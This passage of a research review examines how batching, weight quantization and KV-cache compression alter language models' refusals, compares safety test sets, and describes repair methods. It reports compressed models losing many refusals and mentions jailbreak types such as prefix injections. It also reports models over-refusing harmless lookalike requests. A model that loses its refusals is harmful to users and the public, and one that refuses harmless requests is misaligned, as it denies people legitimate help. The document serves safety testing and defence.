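| Seven prompts that models usually refuse | 8 | 3 | 0.227 |

The last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. The average safety score also fell in all four conditions, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This looks like a small effect of being in a batch at all, although reusing the same prompts makes the evidence weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

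The content of the neighbours made no visible difference. When the tester compared the harmless and jailbreak conditions, 7 of 1,404 labels differed, four in one direction and three in the other. All three models are dense, and the result fits the mechanism described earlier for dense models. The test provides no evidence about mixture-of-experts systems in which requests compete for places. The jailbreaks were also 47% longer than the harmless prompts, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of content.

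#### The 28 unsafe flips

Kadadekar's paper highlights that 28 of the 31 flips in Study C (90%) were towards unsafe. That count covers only the first three of the table's four rows. Including the fourth gives 36 of 42 (86%), so the omission makes little difference.

Repeated counting matters more, because every comparison uses the same unbatched run of each prompt. If a model barely refuses a prompt when it is run alone and complies in every batch, that prompt adds a flip to each row. The counts for each model show that the 28 unsafe flips could come from as few as 12 combinations of prompt and model. The paper's confidence interval of 75% to 97% is too narrow because it treats all 31 flips as independent.

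Banterhearts Research Lab also added its test of direction after seeing the data. It retracted the first version of its report for presenting a "clean null" without mentioning that the flips were lopsided. Adding the test was sensible, but a pattern found this way needs a new experiment to confirm it.

Few of these flips involved a harmful request. Across the three models, only two fewer of 660 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts were refused when batched with jailbreak prompts than when run alone. Most of the overall decline came from TruthfulQA and BBQ, where a change "towards unsafe" means a less truthful or more biased answer.

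### Do flips make models more or less safe?

Study B found the opposite trend to Study C. About two-thirds of its flips were in the safe direction, with 159 towards refusal and 81 towards compliance, the counts mentioned earlier. The paper attributes these counts to the 15 pooled models, but the technical report's breakdown shows that they also include the three larger models. Without those three, the counts are 144 and 76, almost the same proportion.

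The labels "refusal" and "compliance" are also too specific. The report assigns a direction to 97 safety flips in the first seven models, but only about 44 can have come from AdvBench and the jailbreaks. About half of the 97 must therefore be changes in truthfulness or bias scores.

Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that Studies B and C disagree because they tested different models, and that small models may lean towards unsafe flips. Its own earlier data count against this. All three of Study C's models were also in Study B, and there they leaned strongly towards safe:

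| Results for the same three models | Flips towards unsafe | Flips towards safe |
|---|---|---|
| Study A, after a correction to the scoring software | 26 | 18 |
| Study B | 7 | 36 |
| Study C, all four mixes | 36 | 6 |

The reversal is clearest in Llama-3.2-1B. All ten of its recorded flips in Study A were towards unsafe behaviour, while all eleven in Study B were towards safe behaviour. The Study A count predates the scoring correction.

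Hardware is a more likely explanation. Study C ran on a laptop with an RTX 4080 GPU, and Study B on an RTX PRO 6000 server GPU. *Technical Report 138 v2* lists an RTX 4080 laptop for Study A, while the report on Study B lists an A100, but neither is the GPU used in Study B. Different GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, so a boundary prompt may shift in one direction on one machine and in the opposite direction on another. There are so few boundary prompts that a handful of them could determine the direction for a whole study. Nobody has tested this by running the same prompts on both machines, so it remains a guess.

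Developers have to measure the direction of any change in safety behaviour on the system that will serve users, because Study B gives no grounds for assuming that batching makes a model more cautious, and Study C doesn't establish that it makes one less safe.

### How far the results can be trusted

All three studies come from one independent researcher's project, and they share several weaknesses.

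The largest problem with these figures is the automated scoring. Manual review rejected 73% of the candidate safety flips it examined from Study A as scoring errors, and neither Study B nor Study C had a similar review. If the same share of Study B's safety flips were scoring errors, its pooled rate would fall from 0.75% to about 0.2%. The true share could be higher or lower, since the studies' models differ and refuse in different ways. For Study C, an appendix to Kadadekar's paper says that a judge model labelled the responses, but the paper's limitations section and the technical report both say that only pattern matching was used.

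The studies also count repeated prompts as separate observations. Each model in Study B answered 468 safety prompts at five batch sizes, and the confidence intervals treat these as 2,340 independent tests. But a prompt on a boundary may well flip at several sizes. In Study A, for example, a single AdvBench prompt produced five false flips because the software failed to recognise a curly apostrophe.

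Qwen2.5-1.5B had 23 safety flips in Study B, four or five at each batch size, for a rate of 0.98% (reported interval 0.66% to 1.47%). If the same few prompts flipped each time, the evidence is closer to five flips among 468 prompts, and the interval widens to roughly 0.4% to 2.4%. With intervals that wide, many of the differences between models would be too small to distinguish from chance, although the difference between phi-2 and TinyLlama would probably still be large enough.

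Study B ran each prompt only once at each batch size, so it can't show how often a label would change if the batch stayed the same. Study A's flips are less likely to be this kind of random variation, because they disappeared in Study D when Kadadekar reran the candidates with batch-invariant kernels.

The prompts behind these rates come from test sets with far more harmful and misleading questions than ordinary traffic contains, so the rates don't estimate how often real users would see a flip. The models tested are all dense, have at most 14.8 billion parameters, and don't include the leading commercial models of late 2026. The 256-token limit also makes the studies a poor guide to reasoning models, which may write far more than that before they answer.

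A brief search found no independent replications of the safety flips. The closest outside evidence concerns changes in text rather than safety. In Verma's first test of Qwen3-8B, the response to one prompt diverged from the original at token 58 in a batch of eight identical copies, but matched it in batches of 32 and 128. Checking that prompt only at the larger sizes would have missed the change.

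## Which test prompts reveal a change?

Batching changes so few safety labels that the choice of prompts can determine whether a tester sees any change. Labels on boundary prompts are the most likely to flip. Labels on openly harmful requests seldom flip, but the tester still needs those requests to catch serious failures. Neither group gives a fair estimate of how often labels flip overall, so the tester also needs a random sample of prompts.

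### Why openly harmful requests seldom flip

Batching can reverse a decision only when the top two tokens have close scores, as in the padlock example. A thousand harmful requests on which "Sorry" scored five points above "Sure" would probably produce no flips, even on a server where batching flipped many close decisions.

The AdvBench results are consistent with this. Study A's only AdvBench flips were the five false ones caused by a curly apostrophe. For the smaller rerun, *Technical Report 138 v2* reports no flips on 26 AdvBench prompts in any of the three models.

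Prompts that a model always answers cannot reveal lost refusals. When Qwen2.5-3B ran alone in Study B, it refused 83% of the direct requests in the jailbreak set but only 4% of the "prefix injections", which tell the model to open with an agreeable phrase. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 68% of the prefix injections but only 10% of the role-play jailbreaks. A set of jailbreaks that draws both refusals and answers from one model can be nearly useless for another, so testers have to look for boundary prompts separately for each model.

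Public refusal benchmarks have a similar weakness when used to compare models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines several safety test sets. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, where the average was 67%, separated the models well enough for an item-by-item analysis.

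That analysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and *b* is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the pass rate rises as *θ* passes *b*. A small change in *θ* changes *P* by about *aP*(1 − *P*) times as much. That factor is 0.25*a* for an item with a 50% chance of a pass and about 0.01*a* for one with a 99% chance, so the first item responds about 25 times as strongly. The formula describes differences between models, not rounding errors within one, but near-certain refusals are insensitive to both for the same reason.

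An overall HarmBench score also combines different kinds of behaviour. Stewart and colleagues predicted held-out results better when they gave each model separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. They suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorized in training. Testers should count flips separately for each kind of request, because stable refusals of direct requests are weak evidence that responses to the other two kinds are stable.

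Choosing a newer benchmark may not help much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the top models had similar scores. The share that were highly saturated was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

*EvalSafetyGap* adds that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter, and serving configurations need one. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports compressed versions of small models whose refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while their general quality scores barely fell or rose. In one compressed version of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points and quality rose by 8. Direct refusal tests would catch a failure that large, but a test made up only of boundary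 prompts could leave it unclear whether the model still refuses openly harmful requests. Those requests should stay in the test even if their results have never flipped.

### How the test sets compare

The most detailed comparison of test sets comes from Banterhearts Research Lab's results for Study B's first seven models:

| Test set | Prompts per model | Labels changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
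| TruthfulQA | 50 | 47 of 1,750 | 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 120 | 33 of 4,200 | 0.8% |
| MMLU | 285 | 47 of 9,975 | 0.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 200 | 32 of 7,000 | 0.5% |
| AdvBench | 100 | 12 of 3,500 | 0.3% |
| BBQ | 198 | 12 of 6,930 | 0.2% |

The lab recommends TruthfulQA as the most informative single benchmark for detecting batch effects, reasoning that many answers to its questions lie close to the line between true and false. TruthfulQA had the highest flip rate at every batch size, so its top ranking looks fairly secure.

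The 2.7% figure is less reliable because it is based on only 50 questions. Thirteen of the 47 flips occurred at batch size 4, so all 47 could come from as few as 13 of the 350 combinations of model and question, if the same ones flipped repeatedly.

The scoring may also have raised TruthfulQA's flip rate. Study A's software gave each answer a graded score by comparing it with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and counted any change in that score as a flip. If Study B's software worked similarly, a reworded answer could count as a flip even if it was no less true.

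Even a genuine flip on TruthfulQA means something different from a flip on AdvBench. A model that starts repeating a myth about the Great Wall of China has become less reliable, but it hasn't helped anyone commit a crime. The jailbreak prompts are probably more useful for testing harmful compliance, because they came second and a flip on them can mean that the model gave help it had previously refused.

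The lower half of the ranking is unsettled. Even if every comparison were independent, the 95% confidence interval for AdvBench would run from about 0.2% to 0.6%, which includes the rates for MMLU and ARC-Challenge. BBQ came last in Study B but second in the Study A rerun, at 2.6%, behind TruthfulQA at 3.1%. The rerun used only 26 BBQ prompts and favoured ones that had already flipped or scored near a boundary, while Study B used 198 without selecting for either. How robust a test set looks can depend on which of its prompts the tester uses.

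### Harmless lookalikes and local risks

None of the six test sets consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, so Studies A to C do not show whether batching makes models refuse such requests more often. In Study A, no model refused an MMLU or ARC-Challenge question at any batch size, but ordinary science questions are unlikely to trigger refusals.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones matter most for models that already refuse nearly everything harmful. Such a model can hardly refuse more of the harmful prompts, so a shift towards refusal would show up mainly on the harmless ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless boundary questions. Across the models tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of these harmless questions, with a rank correlation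 of 0.836.

A single set of lookalikes can mislead, because a model could easily look well balanced on one set and overcautious on another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared over-refusal on XSTest and on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts, and found that several models refused far more often on XSTest. It attributes the difference to alarming words in plainly innocent requests.

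Public prompt sets also can't cover every product's risks. A pharmacy chatbot, for instance, needs test questions about dangerous doses from both a worried parent and someone planning a poisoning. Using both versions shows whether the model still tells them apart. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures this on biological research prompts with Youden's J, which here is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the models tested but a J near zero, so it refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones.

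J can also reveal a change between configurations that the overall refusal rate hides. Suppose a model running alone refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. In a batch, it refuses 85 of the harmful requests and 15 of the harmless ones. It refuses 100 of 200 requests both times, but J falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

### Building a set of boundary prompts

A tester can build a set for a particular model in the following steps:

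1. Gather a broad pool of openly harmful requests, several kinds of jailbreak, truthfulness and bias questions, and capability controls.
2. Run the pool with greedy decoding in at least two configurations, such as one request at a time and at a typical batch size for the service. Run one configuration twice to catch changes that have nothing to do with batch size. Save the text, the labels and, if the software provides them, the probabilities of the leading tokens.
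3. Keep every prompt whose label changed, whose text changed, or for which refusing and complying were nearly tied. Read the responses behind the changed labels and discard the scoring errors.
4. Add harmless lookalikes and prompts from the product's own risk areas, and put these through the same runs. If an area yields no boundary prompts, write clearer and vaguer versions of its requests until the model's response changes.
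5. Draw a fresh random sample of prompts that played no part in the selection, and use it to estimate the flip rate.

Keeping only prompts whose labels changed would leave very few to test. Study B's first seven models each had only 9 to 26 safety flips across five batch sizes, and some of those may be the same prompt flipping more than once. The text changed far more often, in 6% to 25% of responses depending on the model. At those rates, a pool of 1,000 prompts would yield roughly 60 to 250 candidate prompts at any one batch size.

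Most of these candidates will have unchanged labels, since only about one in 22 changed responses in the seven models had a changed label. The tester can rank them by where the two texts first differ, starting with those whose opening words changed.

Testing more than one batch size also helps. At each batch size from 2 to 32, about 12% of responses changed, and Banterhearts Research Lab concludes that batch size determines which prompts change but not how many. The lab doesn't report how many of the same prompts changed at different sizes, so the benefit of adding another size is uncertain.

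### Why selected prompts overstate the flip rate

The Study A rerun shows both the benefit and the drawback of selecting prompts. The safety flip rate was 1.68% on what *Technical Report 138 v2* calls an enriched subset (107 safety prompts and 80 capability controls per model), compared with 0.51% on the full set.

The enriched set was about three times as efficient as the full set at finding flips, but its 1.68% flip rate overstates how often they happen because the tester had removed many of the stable prompts. According to the report, the full-set rate is more representative, and the higher rate should not be applied to prompts in general.

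Prompts chosen for flipping may also flip less when a tester runs them again. In an invented pool of 1,000 prompts, 20 are boundary prompts that each flip in about half of all configurations, and the other 980 never flip, so the true flip rate is 1%. About 10 prompts flip in a first test, and the tester keeps only those 10. In a new configuration, about five of them flip. That 50% rate is 50 times the true rate for the pool, but only half the 100% rate for the same prompts in the first test. The tester has also discarded the 10 boundary prompts that happened not to flip the first time.

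This drop is an example of regression to the mean. A similar drop occurred when Kadadekar reran 55 of Study A's candidate flips with the standard software. Only 22 flipped, 15 of them in the original direction. The rerun used a different GPU (an H100), so part of the drop may come from the hardware. Some candidates may also have been scoring errors, since selecting prompts whose labels changed picks up the scorer's mistakes as well as real changes in the model's behaviour. Repetition alone can't remove all of these mistakes because some will recur in every rerun, such as those caused by an apostrophe the scorer doesn't recognise.

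A random sample avoids these problems but will contain few flips. A tester who wants to use the selected prompts as well can weight the two groups. Suppose the selection rules flag 10% of the pool. On a fresh run, 8% of the flagged prompts flip, as do 0.2% of a random sample of the rest. The estimate for the whole pool is

$$0.10 \times 8\% + 0.90 \times 0.2\% = 0.98\%$$

The 8% therefore can't come from the run that selected the prompts. The result also applies only to the pool, not to the service's real traffic.

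### Can a single run find boundary prompts?

Running the whole pool several times costs money, so it would be useful to predict from a single run which prompts are likely to flip. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests concentrating on prompts whose safety scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7 when run alone. It bases this on a weak pattern in Study B. In four of the first seven models, prompts with lower scores flipped slightly more often, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.19. The other three models showed no link. In the Study A rerun, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant.

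Neither result is a good test of the advice, because these correlations measure whether flips rise or fall steadily with the score. If prompts in the middle flipped often and those at both ends rarely did, the correlation could be close to zero. The rerun also favoured prompts with scores near 0.5, so the scores varied less and a correlation was harder to detect. On AdvBench and the jailbreaks, the software scores each response as either 0 or 1, so a single greedy run can't produce a score in between.

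The negative correlations in Study B may simply reflect the direction of the flips. Llama-3.2-1B flipped only towards safe behaviour, and a response can only become safer if it starts below the top score. Qwen2.5-3B had ten flips towards unsafe behaviour and six towards safe, and its correlation was close to zero.

Response time is another possible sign. Qwen2.5-1.5B took an average of 813 milliseconds on responses that flipped and 332 on those that didn't. But it took much longer on safety prompts than on capability prompts, and 23 of its 25 flips were on safety prompts, so much of the difference could come from the type of prompt.

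The most direct sign that a prompt may reveal a change is a small gap between the probabilities of the leading tokens, because batching disturbs that gap. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity from the token probabilities of one run, which would take little compute here, although Studies A to C didn't record those probabilities. A near-tie between "Sorry" and "Sure" matters much more than one between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", which both usually begin a refusal. Testers could therefore add up the probabilities of all the common refusal openings and compare the total with that for compliant ones. This would still miss responses that begin neutrally and only later turn towards refusal or compliance.

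### Using changed text to screen models

The output change rate may help a developer decide which models need the closest testing. Across Study B's 15 models, it was the best predictor of the safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909. Phi-2's text changed in 42.9% of responses, and it had the highest flip rate, 2.39%. OLMo-2-1B-SFT's text changed in 2.1% of responses, and its flip rate was 0.17%. A model's refusal rate when run alone had almost no correlation with its flip rate (0.03).

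Part of this link is built in, because a label can't change unless the text does. For any set of prompts,

$$\text{flip rate} = \text{output change rate} \times \text{share of changed responses whose label also changes}$$

If the share of output changes that were safety flips were the same for every model, the correlation between the two rates would be exactly 1. The informative finding is that this share varied less across models than the output change rate did. Dividing the safety flip rate by the output change rate gives a rough estimate of the share, which ranged from 2.9% to 10.4% in the first seven models. The estimate is rough because Banterhearts measured text changes on safety and capability prompts together.

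With 15 models, the correlation is also imprecise. Kadadekar gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.97, and a few extreme models strongly influence the result. In the lab's figures for only the first seven models, the correlation is about 0.66. Without Phi-3.5-mini, whose text changed most, it falls to about 0.1. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results provide no evidence that the screen can rank models whose output change rates are all moderate.

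The lab's rule of thumb is that a model whose text changes in more than 15% of responses at batch size 32 is likely to have a safety flip rate above 1%. Qwen2.5-3B's text changed in 15.1% of responses, but its flip rate was 0.68%. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a higher flip rate, 0.98%, even though its text changed in only 7.7% of responses. A high output change rate is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but a low one isn't enough reason to skip the safety prompts.

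The screen is still attractive because the tester only has to check whether two texts are identical, which requires no judge, labels or manual review. Comparisons between models are fair only if all the models answer the same prompts with the same response limit, since longer responses have more chances to change.

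## How do compression and numerical precision change safety behaviour?

Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory and time, whereas batching changes only how the hardware rounds its sums. Quantization can therefore shift every score the model computes, often by much more than batching does. Measured effects on safety behaviour range from none to the loss of most refusals. Versions with 8 bits per weight usually behave much like the original. At 4 bits, the results depend so heavily on the model and the method that a developer has to test the compressed version directly.

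### Rounding the weights

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so 4-bit quantization stores each weight as a small whole number and keeps one scale for each group of weights. Suppose a group contains 0.70, 0.23, −0.41 and 0.12, and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. A scale of 0.1 fits the largest weight, so the weights are stored as 7, 2, −4 and 1. Multiplying by the scale gives 0.7, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. No weight changes by more than 0.03.

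If the 0.70 were 2.80, the scale would have to rise to 0.4, so 0.23 would become 0.4 and 0.12 would become 0. A single outlier reduces the precision of every weight that shares its scale. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so even this group would lose very little precision.

The safety studies mostly use three formats, GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is a file format popular for running models on personal computers. It rounds weights in small blocks, at levels from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (nominally 2). AWQ and GPTQ usually use 4 bits, and both run sample text through the model first. AWQ finds the weights that handle the strongest signals and rescales them so that rounding affects them less. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error. Both methods are designed to keep the model's calculations close to the original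 on average, but they don't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Cases that a quality test would miss

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) audits this practice across 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Six combinations serve as baselines, leaving 45 comparisons. The audit measures quality with BERTScore (how close a response is in meaning to a reference answer), ROUGE-L (how much wording the two share) and coherence, and tests safety separately with the same four prompt sets as Study B.

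Kadadekar calls a combination a "hidden-danger" case if quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points, or rises, while the refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition, with the falls of 12 to 68 points mentioned earlier. A tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points. These two rows show the largest fall in refusals and one of the smallest:

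| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 220 prompts, the combined size of the AdvBench and jailbreak sets. If that is the total, the compressed Llama model refused 150 fewer prompts than its original, and the compressed Mistral model refused 27 fewer. A developer who looked only at the quality scores would probably have approved both compressed models.

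The cases cluster by format:

| Format | Comparisons | Hidden-danger cases | Largest change in refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, Q8_0 to Q4_K_M | 22 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The refusal rates used to define the ten cases appear to come from phrase matching. The judge's labels show smaller falls, and by those labels the one case at Q3_K_S would not reach the 10-point threshold. However, the paper reports that all ten cases remained after relabelling by a second judge.

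The gap between Q4_K_M and the other two 4-bit formats is harder to explain. All three store weights at similar precision, yet the largest change was under 3 points for Q4_K_M and over 50 for AWQ and GPTQ. The rounding methods differ, but Kadadekar also ran the GGUF versions through one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions through two others, and the baselines seem to come mostly from the GGUF series. If the programs wrapped the prompts differently, for instance, refusals could have fallen for reasons unrelated to rounding. That would also help explain the 8-point rise in quality, since rounding a model's weights seldom improves its answers. The largest figures may therefore not measure the effect of 4-bit weights alone, although a product's developer has the same problem either way, because the version users would get refuses far less.

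### Why quality scores can't replace safety tests

A quality score could replace a safety test only if the two were reliably correlated. Kadadekar calculated the correlation between every quality measure and every safety measure, 36 pairs in all, separately for each model. Every pair had a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative correlation in at least one other. For BERTScore and refusal, the correlation was positive in three models and negative in three. An average across models could therefore look reassuring but have the wrong sign for the model a developer wants to release.

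Some of these correlations probably have their sign by chance, because each is based on nine formats at most. If quality and refusal were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign only about 3% of the time, so mixed signs would be expected. The audit therefore doesn't establish that better quality goes with fewer refusals in some models. Either way, a developer can't use a quality score as a substitute for measuring refusals.

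An independent study, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), found a similar mismatch in medicine. It tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters compressed with GPTQ. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 1.7% of its original score on each of three sets of medical questions, but its refusal rate on 450 harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals. That drop is much smaller than the worst in Kadadekar's audit, and the study identified refusals by keyword search, but testing only medical accuracy would have missed it.

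### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Kadadekar also proposes a cheaper screen to decide which compressed models need full safety testing. Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and in the audit the versions that lost refusals also tended to lose their stock openings. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures that drift with four features of a model's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
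- the number of different openings per refusal
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings (their entropy)
- their average length in tokens

The index compares each feature with its value in the uncompressed model, then adds up the changes:

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *φᵢ* is the absolute value of the change in feature *i*, rescaled so that the smallest change in the audit is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight *wᵢ* is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk.

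The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the number of different openings per refusal rose by 0.405. The entropy measure rose by 0.319, and the average refusal became 68 tokens longer.

With the 0.10 cutoff, the index classified 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for direct safety testing. Those 22 included all nine hidden-danger cases and the near miss. But Kadadekar set the weights and cutoffs using the same 45 versions. Recalculating the weights with each version left out in turn gave the same result, though this check kept the same features and cutoffs, so it can't show how well the index would work on new models. Even without that problem, detecting all ten cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

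There are also simpler alternatives to the index. Counting the different openings per refusal caught nine of the ten cases on its own. Testing every AWQ and GPTQ version and every GGUF version below Q4_K_M, a rule based only on format, would have caught all ten. This rule selects 23 versions for testing, one more than the index, and requires no generated responses. It has the same weakness as the index, because it was devised after looking at the results.

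The index also has a practical drawback. To calculate it, a tester has to send harmful prompts to the compressed model and collect its refusals, and could use the same responses to count how many refusals had disappeared. The index may still be useful as an extra warning sign, but a low score isn't a good reason to skip the safety test, and *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* doesn't present it as one.

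### When compression does little harm

Two 2026 studies tested some of the same small models and reached milder results. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave 313 forbidden requests to six models at three levels of precision. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave harmful requests to two Qwen3 models, 300 to the larger and 450 to the smaller. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful response, by each study's own scoring:

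| Study | Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 13.3 | 19.0 (AWQ: 11.0) |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.7 | 59.8 | 77.6 (AWQ: 60.2) |

At 8 bits, no model changed by more than about 3 points. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B became slightly less harmful in one study and far more harmful in the other. The studies used different prompts, judges and 4-bit methods. Within *Jagged Robustness*, the simpler INT4 method raised the harmful share by 21 points while AWQ raised it by less than 4, so "4-bit" doesn't describe precisely enough what a developer tested.

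The 21-point rise may overstate the added danger. Under INT4, 42% of the small model's responses were incoherent, up from 3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. Any quality check would have caught that. The larger model is more worrying because it stayed coherent under INT4 while its rate of complying with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. Its rise from 14.7% to 19.0% on ordinary harmful requests is only 13 prompts out of 300, which could be chance.

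Other 4-bit results show similarly small changes. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the safe share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to English jailbreaks fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. Gemma-7B's share rose by less than a percentage point with either method.

Most of these studies compare only averages, so the unchanged 4.8% for Qwen3-4B may hide flips that cancelled out.

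Safety losses are much larger when compression includes further training. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often compressed models followed harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat followed 0.3% of them before compression. Three methods that fine-tune the model while quantizing it to 4 bits raised this to between 16.9% and 42.3%, even with harmless training data. When the training data consisted of ten harmful examples, the range was 71% to 85%.

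The 8-bit versions were nearly as bad, at 15.1% to 41.7% with harmless data. Rounding to 8 bits is far finer than rounding to 4, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage. AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, had a smaller effect. With sampling at temperature 0.95, the share of harmful instructions that Llama followed rose from 29.8% to 37.1% at 4 bits and to 35.5% at 8 bits. The 8-bit increase is still larger than the other studies found at that precision, so 8-bit versions still need a check.

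### Repairing a compressed model

The repair method that gives *Q-resafe* its name uses the original model as a teacher. It works in three steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and the compressed model. Mark the original's response as the better of each pair.
2. Estimate which weights matter most for safety, by multiplying each weight by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's predictions.
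3. Train the compressed model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, changing only the weights that matter most, and repeat the estimate from time to time.

Updating 60% of the weights with Q-resafe cut the share of harmful instructions that a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat followed from 42.2% to 1.8%, in 1.2 hours of GPU time. Updating only 20% of the weights reduced the share to 13.9%. In a separate comparison, ordinary preference optimization of all the weights reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2, so updating only selected weights saved time but did not make the model safer.

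For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training. They kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest, which lowered the figure from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the uncompressed model's 29.8%.

Alignment-aware quantization is meant to prevent the damage during compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) leaves the weights frozen and tunes a small set of transformations applied before rounding. The tuning pulls the compressed model's predictions towards the aligned model's. It also pushes them away from a second reference model's, but only for words on which the two references disagree. *Q-realign* (2026) instead uses the quantization step to restore safety that earlier fine-tuning had weakened. This takes under 40 minutes on one consumer GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model.

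A repair creates another version of the model, which may have its own faults. Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to restore medical accuracy by using medical exam questions as GPTQ's sample text, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on that same exam fell from 53.3% to 26.9%. They didn't measure the effect on refusals. Training a model to prefer refusals could also make it refuse harmless requests. The two general usefulness scores in *Q-resafe* aren't designed to detect that, so testers should give a repaired model both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

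### Compressing the attention cache

While a model generates text, the server stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This key-value (KV) cache can take up more memory than anything else in a long conversation, and operators can compress it without changing the weights. A developer who tests the released weights may therefore never see how this compression affects safety behaviour.

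*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of the original model's refusals that flipped to compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% at the same setting. Gemma-2-9B was stable down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits.

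Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but the failure was easy to detect because the model's perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits. Some of the "compliance" may therefore be nonsense.

Most of these results come from simulating the rounding inside the model, but one test used a real vLLM server. In that test, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit floating-point cache in one format (e5m2) and 7.1% in another (e4m3). It had lost only 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding in evenly spaced steps. The two floating-point formats use several bits for the exponent, which leaves fewer for significant digits. An operator who knows only that the cache uses "8 bits" can't tell which of these results to expect.

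Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the outlier problem in the rounding example. Refusal seems to depend on a small part of the model's internal state, while perplexity averages over all of it. If an outlier sets the scale, rounding can wipe out the small values that refusal depends on while barely changing perplexity. Giving each group of 64 values its own scale should prevent this. It cut Gemma's losses at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7% but barely helped Qwen, where the loss was still 88.2%. Keeping the cache for Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9% and used about 7% more cache memory.

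The paper's diagnostic for choosing between these repairs takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. The repair it selected helped in all nine main models, though it restored only about half of Mistral's lost refusals.

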